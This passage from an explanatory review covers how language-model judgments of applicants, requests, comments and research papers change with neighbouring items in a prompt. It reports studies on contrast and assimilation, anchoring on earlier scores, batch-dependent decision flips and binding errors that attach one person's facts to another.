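The same two models shifted much less when the fifty earlier turns were general-knowledge questions instead of a balanced run of judgments. The size of the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't explain most of the effect. But the earlier verdicts were all accurate, so a run of noes was also a run of bad items. The experiment can't show whether the models reacted to the noes or to the poor quality of the items.

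### Separating the facts from the verdicts

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied the two separately. They wrote 65 refund, warranty and similar requests under nine public policies, from companies such as Airbnb and Apple and from the US tax authority. All were close calls that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request, they wrote three near-copies that clearly deserved approval and three that clearly deserved denial. They then showed the model three of these near-copies as past cases, marked APPROVE, marked DENY or with no decision.

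In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. It approved the request in all six runs when it also saw three weaker claims with no decisions, one of them about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. When it instead saw three stronger claims, one from a guest who had no hot water at all in winter, it approved none and called the problem a minor inconvenience. It also approved none when the weaker claims were marked DENY, so it contrasted the request with the facts of the other claims but followed their verdicts.

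The table gives the average change in the approval rate, in percentage points, for all seven models tested.

| Model | Verdicts changed from DENY to APPROVE | Facts changed from weak to strong, no verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
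| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

The verdicts had no detectable effect on Opus, Terra or Sol in these figures, but the facts produced contrast in every model. Yao and colleagues also wrote a set of past cases that differed from the request only on the point that made it a close call. With those cases, the facts moved Opus and Sol by about 41 points, and Sol moved 7.9 points away from the verdicts. Larger models may have learned not to copy a past decision, but the strength of the other cases still affects their judgments.

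These results may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In most batches, strong neighbours also get good verdicts. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests next to strong cases marked APPROVE and 32.1% next to weak cases marked DENY. An experimenter comparing only these two conditions would report mild assimilation of about 8 points and miss two much larger effects that nearly cancel. The same experiment on a model unaffected by the verdicts would probably show contrast.

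How closely the neighbours resemble the item also matters. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts on DeepSeek fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, indistinguishable from zero. The contrast from the facts fell less, from 30.3 points to 16.7. Ten nursing applications are unlikely to be near-copies of one another, so contrast may be the bigger risk for G, though this is a guess based on one model and a different task.

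The contrast also made some decisions worse. Three people used the written policy to judge 40 of the requests. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with their consensus in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often when it saw cases without verdicts, whether strong or weak. The requests were invented close calls, so the average effects should be smaller in an ordinary queue with many easy decisions.

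### Earlier scores left in the context

The context may also contain an earlier score for the same item, as when a person reapplies and an agent's memory holds last month's result. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this case with 20 short texts, including summaries, stories and code reviews. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

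Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition than they did without such information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. But every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment can't show that a high one would raise the result. The models may also have given lower scores because the text had failed before, whatever the number. On one writing task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and that an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. If the number itself were lowering the score, 1.0 should have lowered it more. On a summary task, however,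 lower earlier scores did lead to lower new ones, so the number does matter in some cases.

Earlier labels can mislead a model too. GPT-4.1 checked messaging campaigns for compliance with content rules, and the prompt sometimes included a wrong label from an earlier check. Of the 167 cases it had classified correctly without the label, it switched to the wrong label in 17. An instruction to disregard earlier results reduced this to 7 of 163. The same kind of warning didn't help on the summary task, where the drop was 0.43 points without it and 0.46 with it.

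### Students, applicants and patients

For *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 180 reports in which graduate students on a software engineering course discussed a research paper. They had Grok 4.1 Fast grade the first 50 in three ways: each in a fresh conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They repeated each procedure three times and averaged the grades.

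Both sequences produced significantly different grades from fresh conversations (p < 0.001), though not from each other (p = 0.151). The students' relative standing also changed, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if that standing is the same in two sets of grades. The correlation was 0.37 between fresh conversations and alphabetical order, 0.51 between fresh conversations and reverse order, and 0.53 between the two sequences. When Grok graded the full set of reports repeatedly in fresh conversations, the correlation between runs was always at least 0.67. Those were single runs, which are noisier than averages of three, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the lower figures.

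Zhou and colleagues also checked what share of the reports that human markers graded low ended up in the bottom fifth of Grok's ranking. It was 42% with fresh conversations, 33% in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse order. These percentages match 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so they are weak evidence that fresh conversations are more accurate. The study shows that the conversation history changed students' grades, but it doesn't show which students gained. It also can't distinguish contrast from assimilation, because Zhou and colleagues didn't control whether a report followed good or bad ones.

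Nobody seems to have published the direct equivalent of the human interview experiments, with a fixed résumé, essay or patient record scored after strong neighbours and again after weak ones. The nearest studies answer other questions:

- *Résumés.* *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested whether adding an irrelevant extra candidate changes whom a model hires. Both concern a choice between people, not one person's score against a fixed standard.
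- *Patients.* *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) is about triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but the anchor is the patient's own first complaint, not another patient.
- *Student admissions.* A 2024 paper by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues measured sequential bias in tasks that included admissions decisions. Xie and Alanwar cite it as evidence that models carry earlier decisions forward.

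The refund and warranty requests are therefore the closest thing to a controlled experiment on people's cases, and the people in them are invented.

### Explaining the direction

The simplest explanation of contrast is that good neighbours raise the standard an item has to meet. If so, the neighbours' content alone should change a judgment, even when no verdicts are visible, and weak neighbours should raise judgments as strong ones lower them. Yao and colleagues' results for cases shown without verdicts fit this explanation well. With the closely matched set, strong cases lowered approval in all six Claude and GPT models compared with a search that returned no cases. Weak cases raised approval in five of the six models with at least one of the two sets. The contrast in Chen, Liu and colleagues' passages also fits, although the models' own earlier scores could have contributed there.

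Yao and colleagues suggest an alternative called discriminative inference, in which the general standard doesn't change. Instead, the model notices what a request lacks by comparing it with a stronger case, then counts that against the request even if the policy doesn't require it. This is similar to Mussweiler's difference testing in people. To separate the two accounts, Yao and colleagues compared requests that the human judges would approve with requests the judges would deny. DeepSeek's contrast was about 25 points in both groups, so the comparison didn't distinguish between the accounts. The difference may matter little in practice, because under either account the guest with the lukewarm shower loses the refund when another guest had a worse holiday.

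If models imitate earlier answers, they should assimilate, saying yes more often after a run of yeses. DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna did so when the verdicts on past cases were changed. It doesn't seem to matter whether the earlier answers are the model's own. In a separate test with invented company policies, the verdicts shifted DeepSeek's answers by 41 to 46 points whether the past cases came in the user's message, in a tool's output or in a message attributed to the model. The effect nearly disappeared when the past cases weren't near-copies of the request, so DeepSeek was probably copying the answer to the most similar case more than continuing a streak. Temkit's results would support imitation if the text described their signs correctly, but according to the formula they count against it.

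Anchoring also predicts assimilation, but only when a number is visible, and the pull should depend on how high or low that number is. The low earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment fit the first condition but only sometimes the second. A neighbour's score may be a weaker anchor than an item's own. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' batches, a model that judged the earlier passages correctly would have written a row of 3s or a row of 0s before reaching the later ones. The later scores mostly moved away from those numbers, so contrast outweighed any anchoring.

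A model might also have an implied quota, like the private targets that some interviewers may set themselves. Models may do something similar when they generate random sequences. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Gemma, a Google model, switched between heads and tails too often when they generated coin flips. The evidence for a quota in judgment tasks is weak. A quota can't explain why cases without verdicts cause contrast, since there are no approvals to count. It also predicts that APPROVE labels should make the next approval less likely, but only Sol showed that effect, and only with the closely matched cases.

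Temkit's results across conversation lengths also count against the quota explanation. With a quota of half yes answers, a conversation in which 90% of answers have been no is about 2 yeses short after 5 turns and 20 short after 50, so the bias toward yes should grow, but the effect stayed the same. Xie and Alanwar found that the small model Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when they were presented alone and 31% when they were presented in batches. A quota for harmful comments in each batch could explain the drop, but a change of standard would explain it equally well.

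More than one of these processes can occur in the same prompt. Xie and Alanwar changed decisions both by editing the neighbours' texts and by editing the verdicts already written. Suppose the ward manager moves the outstanding J to the first slot, and the model gives J a 19. J's application would then tend to lower G's score, while the 19 might raise it. In a model that copies earlier verdicts, the two effects could roughly cancel out. In one that behaves like Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, G would more likely lose points, and if her application is worth about 14, she could lose her place on the shortlist.

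## How often a verdict changes when the neighbours change

In most experiments on contrast and assimilation, researchers chose strong or weak neighbours on purpose. When a ward manager pastes in applications as they arrive, each application's neighbours are a matter of chance. Xie and Alanwar studied this more ordinary situation by measuring how many decisions change between two runs that differ only in how the items happen to be batched.

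### The same items in new batches

The experiment used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the first, models rated the harm in social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful if it reached the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person. In the second, they marked short answers to science questions as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and only "correct" counted as a yes. In the third, they guessed a customer's star rating from the text of the review, and four or more stars counted as a yes. Each model judged every item alone, then judged all 2,000 in batches of 25, using three different random divisions into batches.

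Xie and Alanwar also measured how many decisions changed after a trivial edit. They kept some batches as they were and only renamed the item labels ("c0" became "m0", and so on) or reworded the instruction. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed between two random divisions, with the larger of the two trivial-edit percentages in brackets. The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

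| Model | Harm in comments | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) | – |
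| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) | – |

New batches changed 11–22% of the five smaller models' decisions on comments and short answers, and 6–15% of the four larger models' decisions. This was roughly two to three and a half times as many as the trivial edits changed. Across six arrangements, a given small model answered both yes and no for between a quarter and a half of the items.

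Star ratings were much more stable, probably because they are easier to judge. New batches changed the number of stars for 16–21% of reviews, but most of these moved between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as four and five stars. Some requirements for the nursing post are similarly easy to judge, such as whether the applicant is registered. Judging whether an application shows that somebody can explain sensitive matters to patients is probably more like judging a comment or a short answer.

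Rounding differences can't account for these results. Servers compute many requests at once, which slightly changes how they round numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured this effect on a very small model. Rounding changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, about 0.2%, and in every case the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. But Qwen3-4B gave its verdict on the student's answer about the range of tolerance a probability of at least 85%, both when it marked the answer correct and when it marked it only partially correct. Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction didn't change the verdict in the first batch.

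New batches change fewer verdicts on items where the model is confident. When a model judged a comment or short answer alone and put the probability of a yes below 10% or above 90%, new batches changed 6–21% of its decisions. They changed 14–38% of its decisions on less certain items.

Neither telling the models to judge items separately nor using smaller batches helped much. The prompt for short answers included the line "Each answer is graded on its own" and the prompt for comments had no such line, but the flip rates on the two tasks were similar. The line may have helped a little, since no run tested the short-answer prompt without it. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the models made on items alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

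It is uncertain how far these rates apply to G. All nine models are open models, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and they wrote their verdicts without reasoning first. Larger models changed fewer decisions on average (10.1%, against 14.8% for smaller ones), but Qwen3-32B changed nearly as many on comments as Qwen3-8B did. The items were also at most 420 characters long, much shorter than a full file on a person. A nursing application gives the model more evidence about the applicant, which might make verdicts steadier, but a batch of applications also contains far more text about other people.

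Some evidence comes from Xie and Alanwar's earlier test of a closed model on two sets of Chinese comments. Judging comments in batches of 16 instead of singly changed 9.2% and 10.7% of the model's decisions. Running the same batches a second time changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

### How much is order, slot or membership

A new random batch changes an item's slot, the batch's order and its membership together. To separate their effects, Xie and Alanwar also made batches that changed only some of the three. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on harmful comments, averaged over all three divisions.

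| What changes | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Order and membership | 13.0% |
| Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Reshuffling a batch changes order and slot but keeps the same 25 comments together. Replacing the neighbours as well raises the flip rate from 12.8% to 14.9%, so batch membership adds 2.1 points, about a seventh of the total. The same subtraction gives 1.9 points for slot, and nearly all the rest comes from order. Across the five smaller models and both tasks, order accounted for 62–80% of the flips and membership for 0–14%. The order figure includes hardware noise, which varies between runs.

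This doesn't show that the neighbours hardly matter. If G stays in seventh place while the outstanding J moves from last to first, only the order has changed, but any effect on G still comes from another applicant. Random batches of 24 comments from the same pool also tend to contain a similar mix of harmless and harmful ones. Who is in the batch would probably matter more if one batch held all the applicants from a strong nursing school and another held everybody else. In the Chinese test, grouping comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% and 8.7% of decisions at the same batch size, though this also changed order and slot.

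### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

G's neighbours can affect her verdict through their applications and through the verdicts the model has already written. Xie and Alanwar tested both by stopping a small model just before it wrote the verdict on a target item, editing its context, and reading the probability of each possible verdict. They did this for 200 targets per task, each placed once in the middle of a batch and once at the end. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five models on comments and short answers.

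| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced with those from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both replaced | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those the neighbours get alone | 2–12% |

Both channels affect the verdict. Lowering the earlier verdicts changed up to half of the decisions, even though every comment or answer in the prompt stayed the same. These are counts of changed decisions, so they don't show whether the target's verdict moved toward the lowered verdicts or away from them.

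Replacing both the neighbours' texts and their verdicts changed fewer decisions than replacing either one alone in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. One likely reason is that replacing only one leaves verdicts that don't fit the texts, and this mismatch makes the model less certain about the target. The figures for replacing one alone may therefore overstate the separate effect of texts or verdicts in an ordinary prompt, where the verdicts belong to the texts.

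The first slot shows the effect of the other texts more clearly, because the model has not yet written any verdicts when it judges that item. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other slots tested. If the manager moved G to the top of the batch, G's verdict would probably depend less on the order of the other applicants, but the manager can do this for only one applicant per batch.

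### Why a small shift changes many decisions

Even small changes in score can flip many decisions, so a flip rate of 10 or 20% doesn't necessarily mean that neighbours change scores a great deal. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model. An item's underlying score is its average over all contexts plus a random amount that depends on the current one, and the decision is a yes if that score is above the threshold.

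Let D be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the context, and let h be the distance of the threshold from the average score, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution and D is small, two random contexts give an item different decisions with probability

(√(2D)/π) · e^(−h²/2)

approximately. When half of the items get a yes, h is 0 and the second factor is 1. If the context supplies 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. If it supplies 10%, the exact figure is 14.4%. Ten times the variance produces only about three times as many flips, because flips grow with the square root of the variance.

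The nursing scores show why. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 3 points and half of the applicants reach the threshold of 14. If the context supplies 1% of the variance, the shifts it causes have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. That is small on a 20-point scale, but it is enough to change the decision on applicants within about a third of a point of 14, and in a large pool there are always some. The number of applicants that close to the threshold grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the shifts, which is the square root of their variance.

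A more selective threshold lowers the flip rate but makes applicants who pass more likely to fail in a different batch. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, about 16% of applicants pass. When context accounts for 1% of the variance, it changes the decision on 2.7% of all applicants. Half of these, about 1.4% of all applicants, pass in the first batch and fail in the second. They make up about one in 12 of those who passed the first time, compared with one in 22 when half of the applicants pass.

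In the real data, context accounted for 6–24% of the variance on comments and short answers, and less than 1% on star ratings. The model also predicted results that Xie and Alanwar hadn't used to fit it. For example, it estimated the share of items with mixed decisions over six arrangements to within 0.4 percentage points on average. The model assumes that context affects every item by the same typical amount, which is probably wrong. When Xie and Alanwar put each item in fifteen batches, the share with mixed decisions was 1.8 percentage points higher than the model predicted, so context seems to affect some items more than others. G's own risk may therefore differ from the flip rate for the whole pool.

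### Why accuracy barely changes

Most people who check a batched grader compare its verdicts with human labels, which could easily miss verdicts that depend on the other items in the batch. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC to measure this agreement. For harmful comments, AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Judging items in batches instead of alone changed the five smaller models' AUROC on comments and short answers by between −0.033 and +0.010. It raised the four larger models' AUROC on comments by 0.011 to 0.057, so someone validating them on labelled comments would have approved batching, even though 8.4–14.6% of their decisions changed from one set of batches to another.

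That rise seems to come largely from fewer tied scores, not from the larger models becoming much better at recognising harm. When they judged comments alone, they put 36–52% of them on the same level, and the many resulting ties lowered AUROC. In batches they put only 21–39% there. With a finer score that avoids ties, the advantage largely disappears.

In the earlier nursing example, two batches were both 80% accurate but disagreed about four applicants in ten. The small models had error rates of 20–38% on comments and short answers, so two equally accurate sets of batches could in theory disagree on up to 41–74% of items, depending on the model and task. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in medical diagnosis, where equally valid models can give the same patient different results only because they were trained with different random seeds,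 the numbers that set the random choices made in training.

The square-root rule is another reason, because the loss of AUROC grows with the variance, not its square root. Suppose that scores averaged over many contexts have an AUROC of 0.80, and that a single batch's context supplies 10% of the variance among comments with the same label. AUROC then falls only to about 0.79. But with a threshold midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless comments, about 12% of decisions would differ between two batches.

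Pipal and colleagues can be right that most models lose less than 2 points of accuracy when they label tweets in batches of 25 to 100, even if many individual labels change. Suppose a model decides whether tweets are relevant to a topic, and is 90% accurate when it sees them one at a time and 89% accurate when it sees them in batches. At least 1% of its decisions must have changed, but as many as 21% could have.

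Their experiment can't show where in that range the true figure falls. They shuffled the 3,962 tweets once and kept that order throughout, so no tweet appeared in two different random batches of the same size. But they published the models' raw outputs, so anyone could count how many labels changed between single tweets and batches of 25, without running a model again.

Pipal and colleagues also argue that the error from batching is acceptable because it is smaller than the disagreement between their human coders, 6–21% of labels. But the 2-point figure for batching is a net change in accuracy, so gains cancel losses, while the human figure counts every tweet on which two coders disagreed. Human disagreement should be compared with a flip rate instead. Flip rates on comments and short answers were 6–22%, about the same as the human disagreement on tweets, although the texts and tasks were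 different.

Even totals can shift, because the changes don't always cancel out. Gemma-4-E4B flagged far fewer comments in batches than when it judged them one at a time, yet its AUROC went up slightly. The two methods would give very different estimates of how much harmful content a website carries. The shift also varies by model. In an earlier sample, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of the comments about race when it judged them alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B went from 49% to 55%.

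### Screening research papers

The same gap between totals and individual decisions appears when models screen papers for systematic reviews. Researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question, and begin by reading thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models screen 6,642 papers from five software engineering reviews. They compared the decisions made when papers were screened one at a time with those made in batches of 20.

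Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 16.0% on average. It changed 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, and 5.7% on average. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes are probably noise, since adding one sentence to its batched prompts, giving the true share of papers that belonged in the review, changed 0.9–9.3% of its decisions. The same sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions, so chance is a much less likely explanation for Llama's changes.

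The next table shows how batching changed the share of papers each model kept, in percentage points.

| Share of papers that belonged in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Judging papers in batches led Llama to keep more of them when few belonged and fewer when about half did. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model judging 20 papers together moves towards a middling acceptance rate. In the first review, an average batch held only 0.6 papers that belonged, so a model inclined to accept a few from every batch would accept some it would otherwise reject. This resembles the tendency, described in Parducci's theory, to use each part of a rating scale about equally often. If models treat applicants the same way, an applicant could pass too easily in a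 weak pool or fail in a pool where everyone meets the standard.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. Only one review had a balanced mix, and GPT-5-mini hardly shifted in the three reviews with the fewest relevant papers. The true inclusion rate didn't help Llama either, even in the balanced review, where about half of the papers deserved to stay. In that review, 80 of Llama's 300 decisions changed, and the published figures imply that 78 of those went from keeping a paper to rejecting it. So the change was almost entirely towards a stricter standard, with very little random scatter.

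A better overall score can hide worse individual decisions. Llama screened 2,048 papers for a review of research on the quality of code comments, and only 71 were relevant. Screening the papers in batches instead of singly raised Llama's F2 score, which penalises missing a relevant paper more heavily than keeping an irrelevant one, from 0.37 to 0.46. Yet 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. In batches, Llama kept 29 relevant papers and 72 irrelevant ones that it had rejected when it read them singly. The totals imply that it also rejected 13 relevant papers that it had kept when it read them singly. For a review, a net gain of 16 relevant papers may well be worth some extra reading. But if the papers had been job applicants, 13 qualified people would have been rejected because of the batch.

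### Which verdict is closer to the human one

When an item's verdict changes in a batch, the verdict it got alone isn't always the better one. Xie and Alanwar put each comment and short answer in fifteen random batches and took the majority decision. For 8.4–17.8% of items, the majority decision differed from the one the model made on the item alone, so batching produces a systematic difference as well as random scatter. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority agreed with the human label on more than half of these items, and in one case on 83% of them.

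A medical screening task produced a larger gap in favour of batching. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 papers, of which 93 were relevant to a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant papers when it saw one at a time and 98% in batches of 200. This could be the same shift towards acceptance that Hida and colleagues found in Llama when few papers belonged. Larger batches don't always help, since GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant papers in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400. Fagerberg and colleagues kept the papers in one fixed order and report only overall rates, so their results don't show how many individual decisions changed.

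Batching search passages helped most when researchers combined many runs. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score legal passages from 0 to 3 for relevance, then measured how well the scores ranked relevant passages above irrelevant ones, with 100% being perfect. A single run scored 32% with one passage per prompt and 30% with thirty in random order. Averaging fifteen runs raised these results to 41% and 45%. The researchers think that varied neighbours make the model's mistakes more varied, so more of them cancel out. But their measure compares passages with each other, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee better decisions against a fixed pass mark.

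The student reports that Zhou and colleagues collected are closer to decisions about people, and the result there depended on the cutoff used in Grok's ranking. With fresh conversations, more of the reports that human markers had graded low fell in the bottom fifth than with either long conversation. The bottom two-fifths included 50% of those reports with fresh conversations and with the long conversation in reverse order, but 33% with the long conversation in alphabetical order.

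## When facts or instructions in one person's file affect another person

Strong files elsewhere in the prompt can lower a person's score by shifting the standard, even when the model has read every file correctly. The model may also confuse the files, judging a person on a fact that is true only of somebody else or following an instruction that belongs to somebody else's file.

### A fact attached to the wrong person

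Suppose a clinician puts two patients' files in one prompt and asks for a treatment plan for each. Mr Kane is allergic to penicillin and Mr Khan is allergic to aspirin. The model swaps the allergies, so it recommends penicillin for Mr Kane's chest infection and aspirin for Mr Khan's chest pain. This is a binding error, in which the model attaches a fact about one person to another. An automatic check that only looked for each allergy somewhere in the prompt would miss the swap, because both allergies are there.

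A binding error is easier to prove than a shifted standard. Anyone can compare the plan with Mr Kane's file and see the mistake, but a 13 for G looks reasonable until someone rescores her application alongside different applicants. Binding errors can also harm people far from the decision threshold. A half-point shift matters only to an applicant near 14, but even J could be rejected because of another applicant's lapsed registration.

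### How models look up who has what

To answer a question about Mr Kane, a model has to find the facts that go with his name. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models do this with simple lists. In one, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They found three kinds of retrieval:

- *Positional.* Tim is in the fourth pair, so the model takes the item from the fourth pair.
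- *Lexical.* The model looks for the item that goes with the name "Tim".
- *Reflexive.* The model follows a pointer to the answer word itself, "tea". Models need this for questions such as who loves tea. They process text from left to right, so they can't store "tea" with "Tim" before they have reached it.

All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patching, which means copying a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token) from one prompt into another. The experiment has four steps:

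1. The model reads the original list and the question about Tim, and answers "tea".
2. The model reads an altered list, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, with a question about Ann. The researchers save the activations at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer.
3. The model reads the original prompt again, but the researchers overwrite the activations at its last token with the saved ones.
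4. The researchers check the new answer. "Jam" points to positional retrieval, because Ann came second in the altered list and jam is second in the original. "Ale" points to lexical retrieval, because ale goes with Ann in the original. "Pie" points to reflexive retrieval, because the saved pointer led to "pie".

The researchers tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but in Gemma 2 2B it explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the patched position. The researchers modelled the score Y_i for the item in group i as

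Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

The w's are the strengths of the three signals. N is a bell curve centred on the position i_P, and each 1{…} equals 1 for the group that the name or the pointer picks out and 0 for every other group. The curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. With a standard deviation of half a place, the next person in the list gets 14% of the positional score of the person at i_P. With a standard deviation of two places, the next person gets 88%, so position hardly distinguishes the two people. The full formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to Gemma 2 2B's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by treating every group as equally likely.

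This suggests that a patient in the middle of a long queue is most at risk of getting an adjacent patient's facts, but that is only an inference, because the experiment measured answers after patching, not spontaneous mistakes. Longer files might increase the risk, since Gemma 2 2B's lexical signal weakened and its positional signal became less precise when the researchers put more filler text between the groups.

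When a model reads one person's file, its activations also hold information about the previous person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads facts from activations. The probe could recover a character's trait from the activations on that character's description, and usually the previous character's trait too. The model represented the two in largely separate forms, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

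The model didn't use the prior-entity slot to look up individual facts, where it could have caused binding errors. In another experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model for the name of the tall character and patched in activations from a list where two characters had swapped traits. The answer changed when they patched the words about those two characters, but not when they patched the words about the characters who came after them. The model did use the slot to work out who followed whom and whether adjacent characters had opposite traits. The slot might therefore help a model compare an applicant with the one before, though nobody has tested this on judgments.

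Compressed sentences cause more errors. Most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested often went wrong on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where two people share one object. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 also made frequent mistakes, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A handover note saying that Mr Khan takes and Mr Kane must avoid penicillin has the same risky structure. However, the models had to answer immediately, and a model that reasons first could split the sentence into separate facts.

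### Detecting and repairing binding errors

When a model gives the wrong answer, it may have lost the right pairing, or it may still hold it in its activations but not use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight noun-action pairs, 64 random tokens and a question about which action went with one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11% for Pythia-410M to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, with Qwen2.5-7B at 57%.

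Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyse. When they answered wrongly, a probe still found the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. Disagreement between the probe and the model can therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score positive if the probe and model agreed and negative if they didn't. This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, raising AUROC by 0.079. But it was not clearly better than predictive entropy, a simpler measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

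To correct errors, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the probe's answer whenever the two gave different answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 89.0% to 89.7%. The method also made 3% to 36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

Medical records would add a difficulty, because staff correct them. When a later line in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, the probe did little better than chance on the model's mistakes. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which a hospital using a commercial model over the internet wouldn't normally have.

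### The right action for the wrong person

An agent can act on a binding error, for example by sending a rejection to the wrong applicant. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models, including Amazon Nova Premier and Llama 3.3 70B, on 60 office tasks such as emailing one of several people called Alex. The models never chose the wrong tool in 1,800 runs, but in the four set-ups that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, document or other target in 24–26% of runs.

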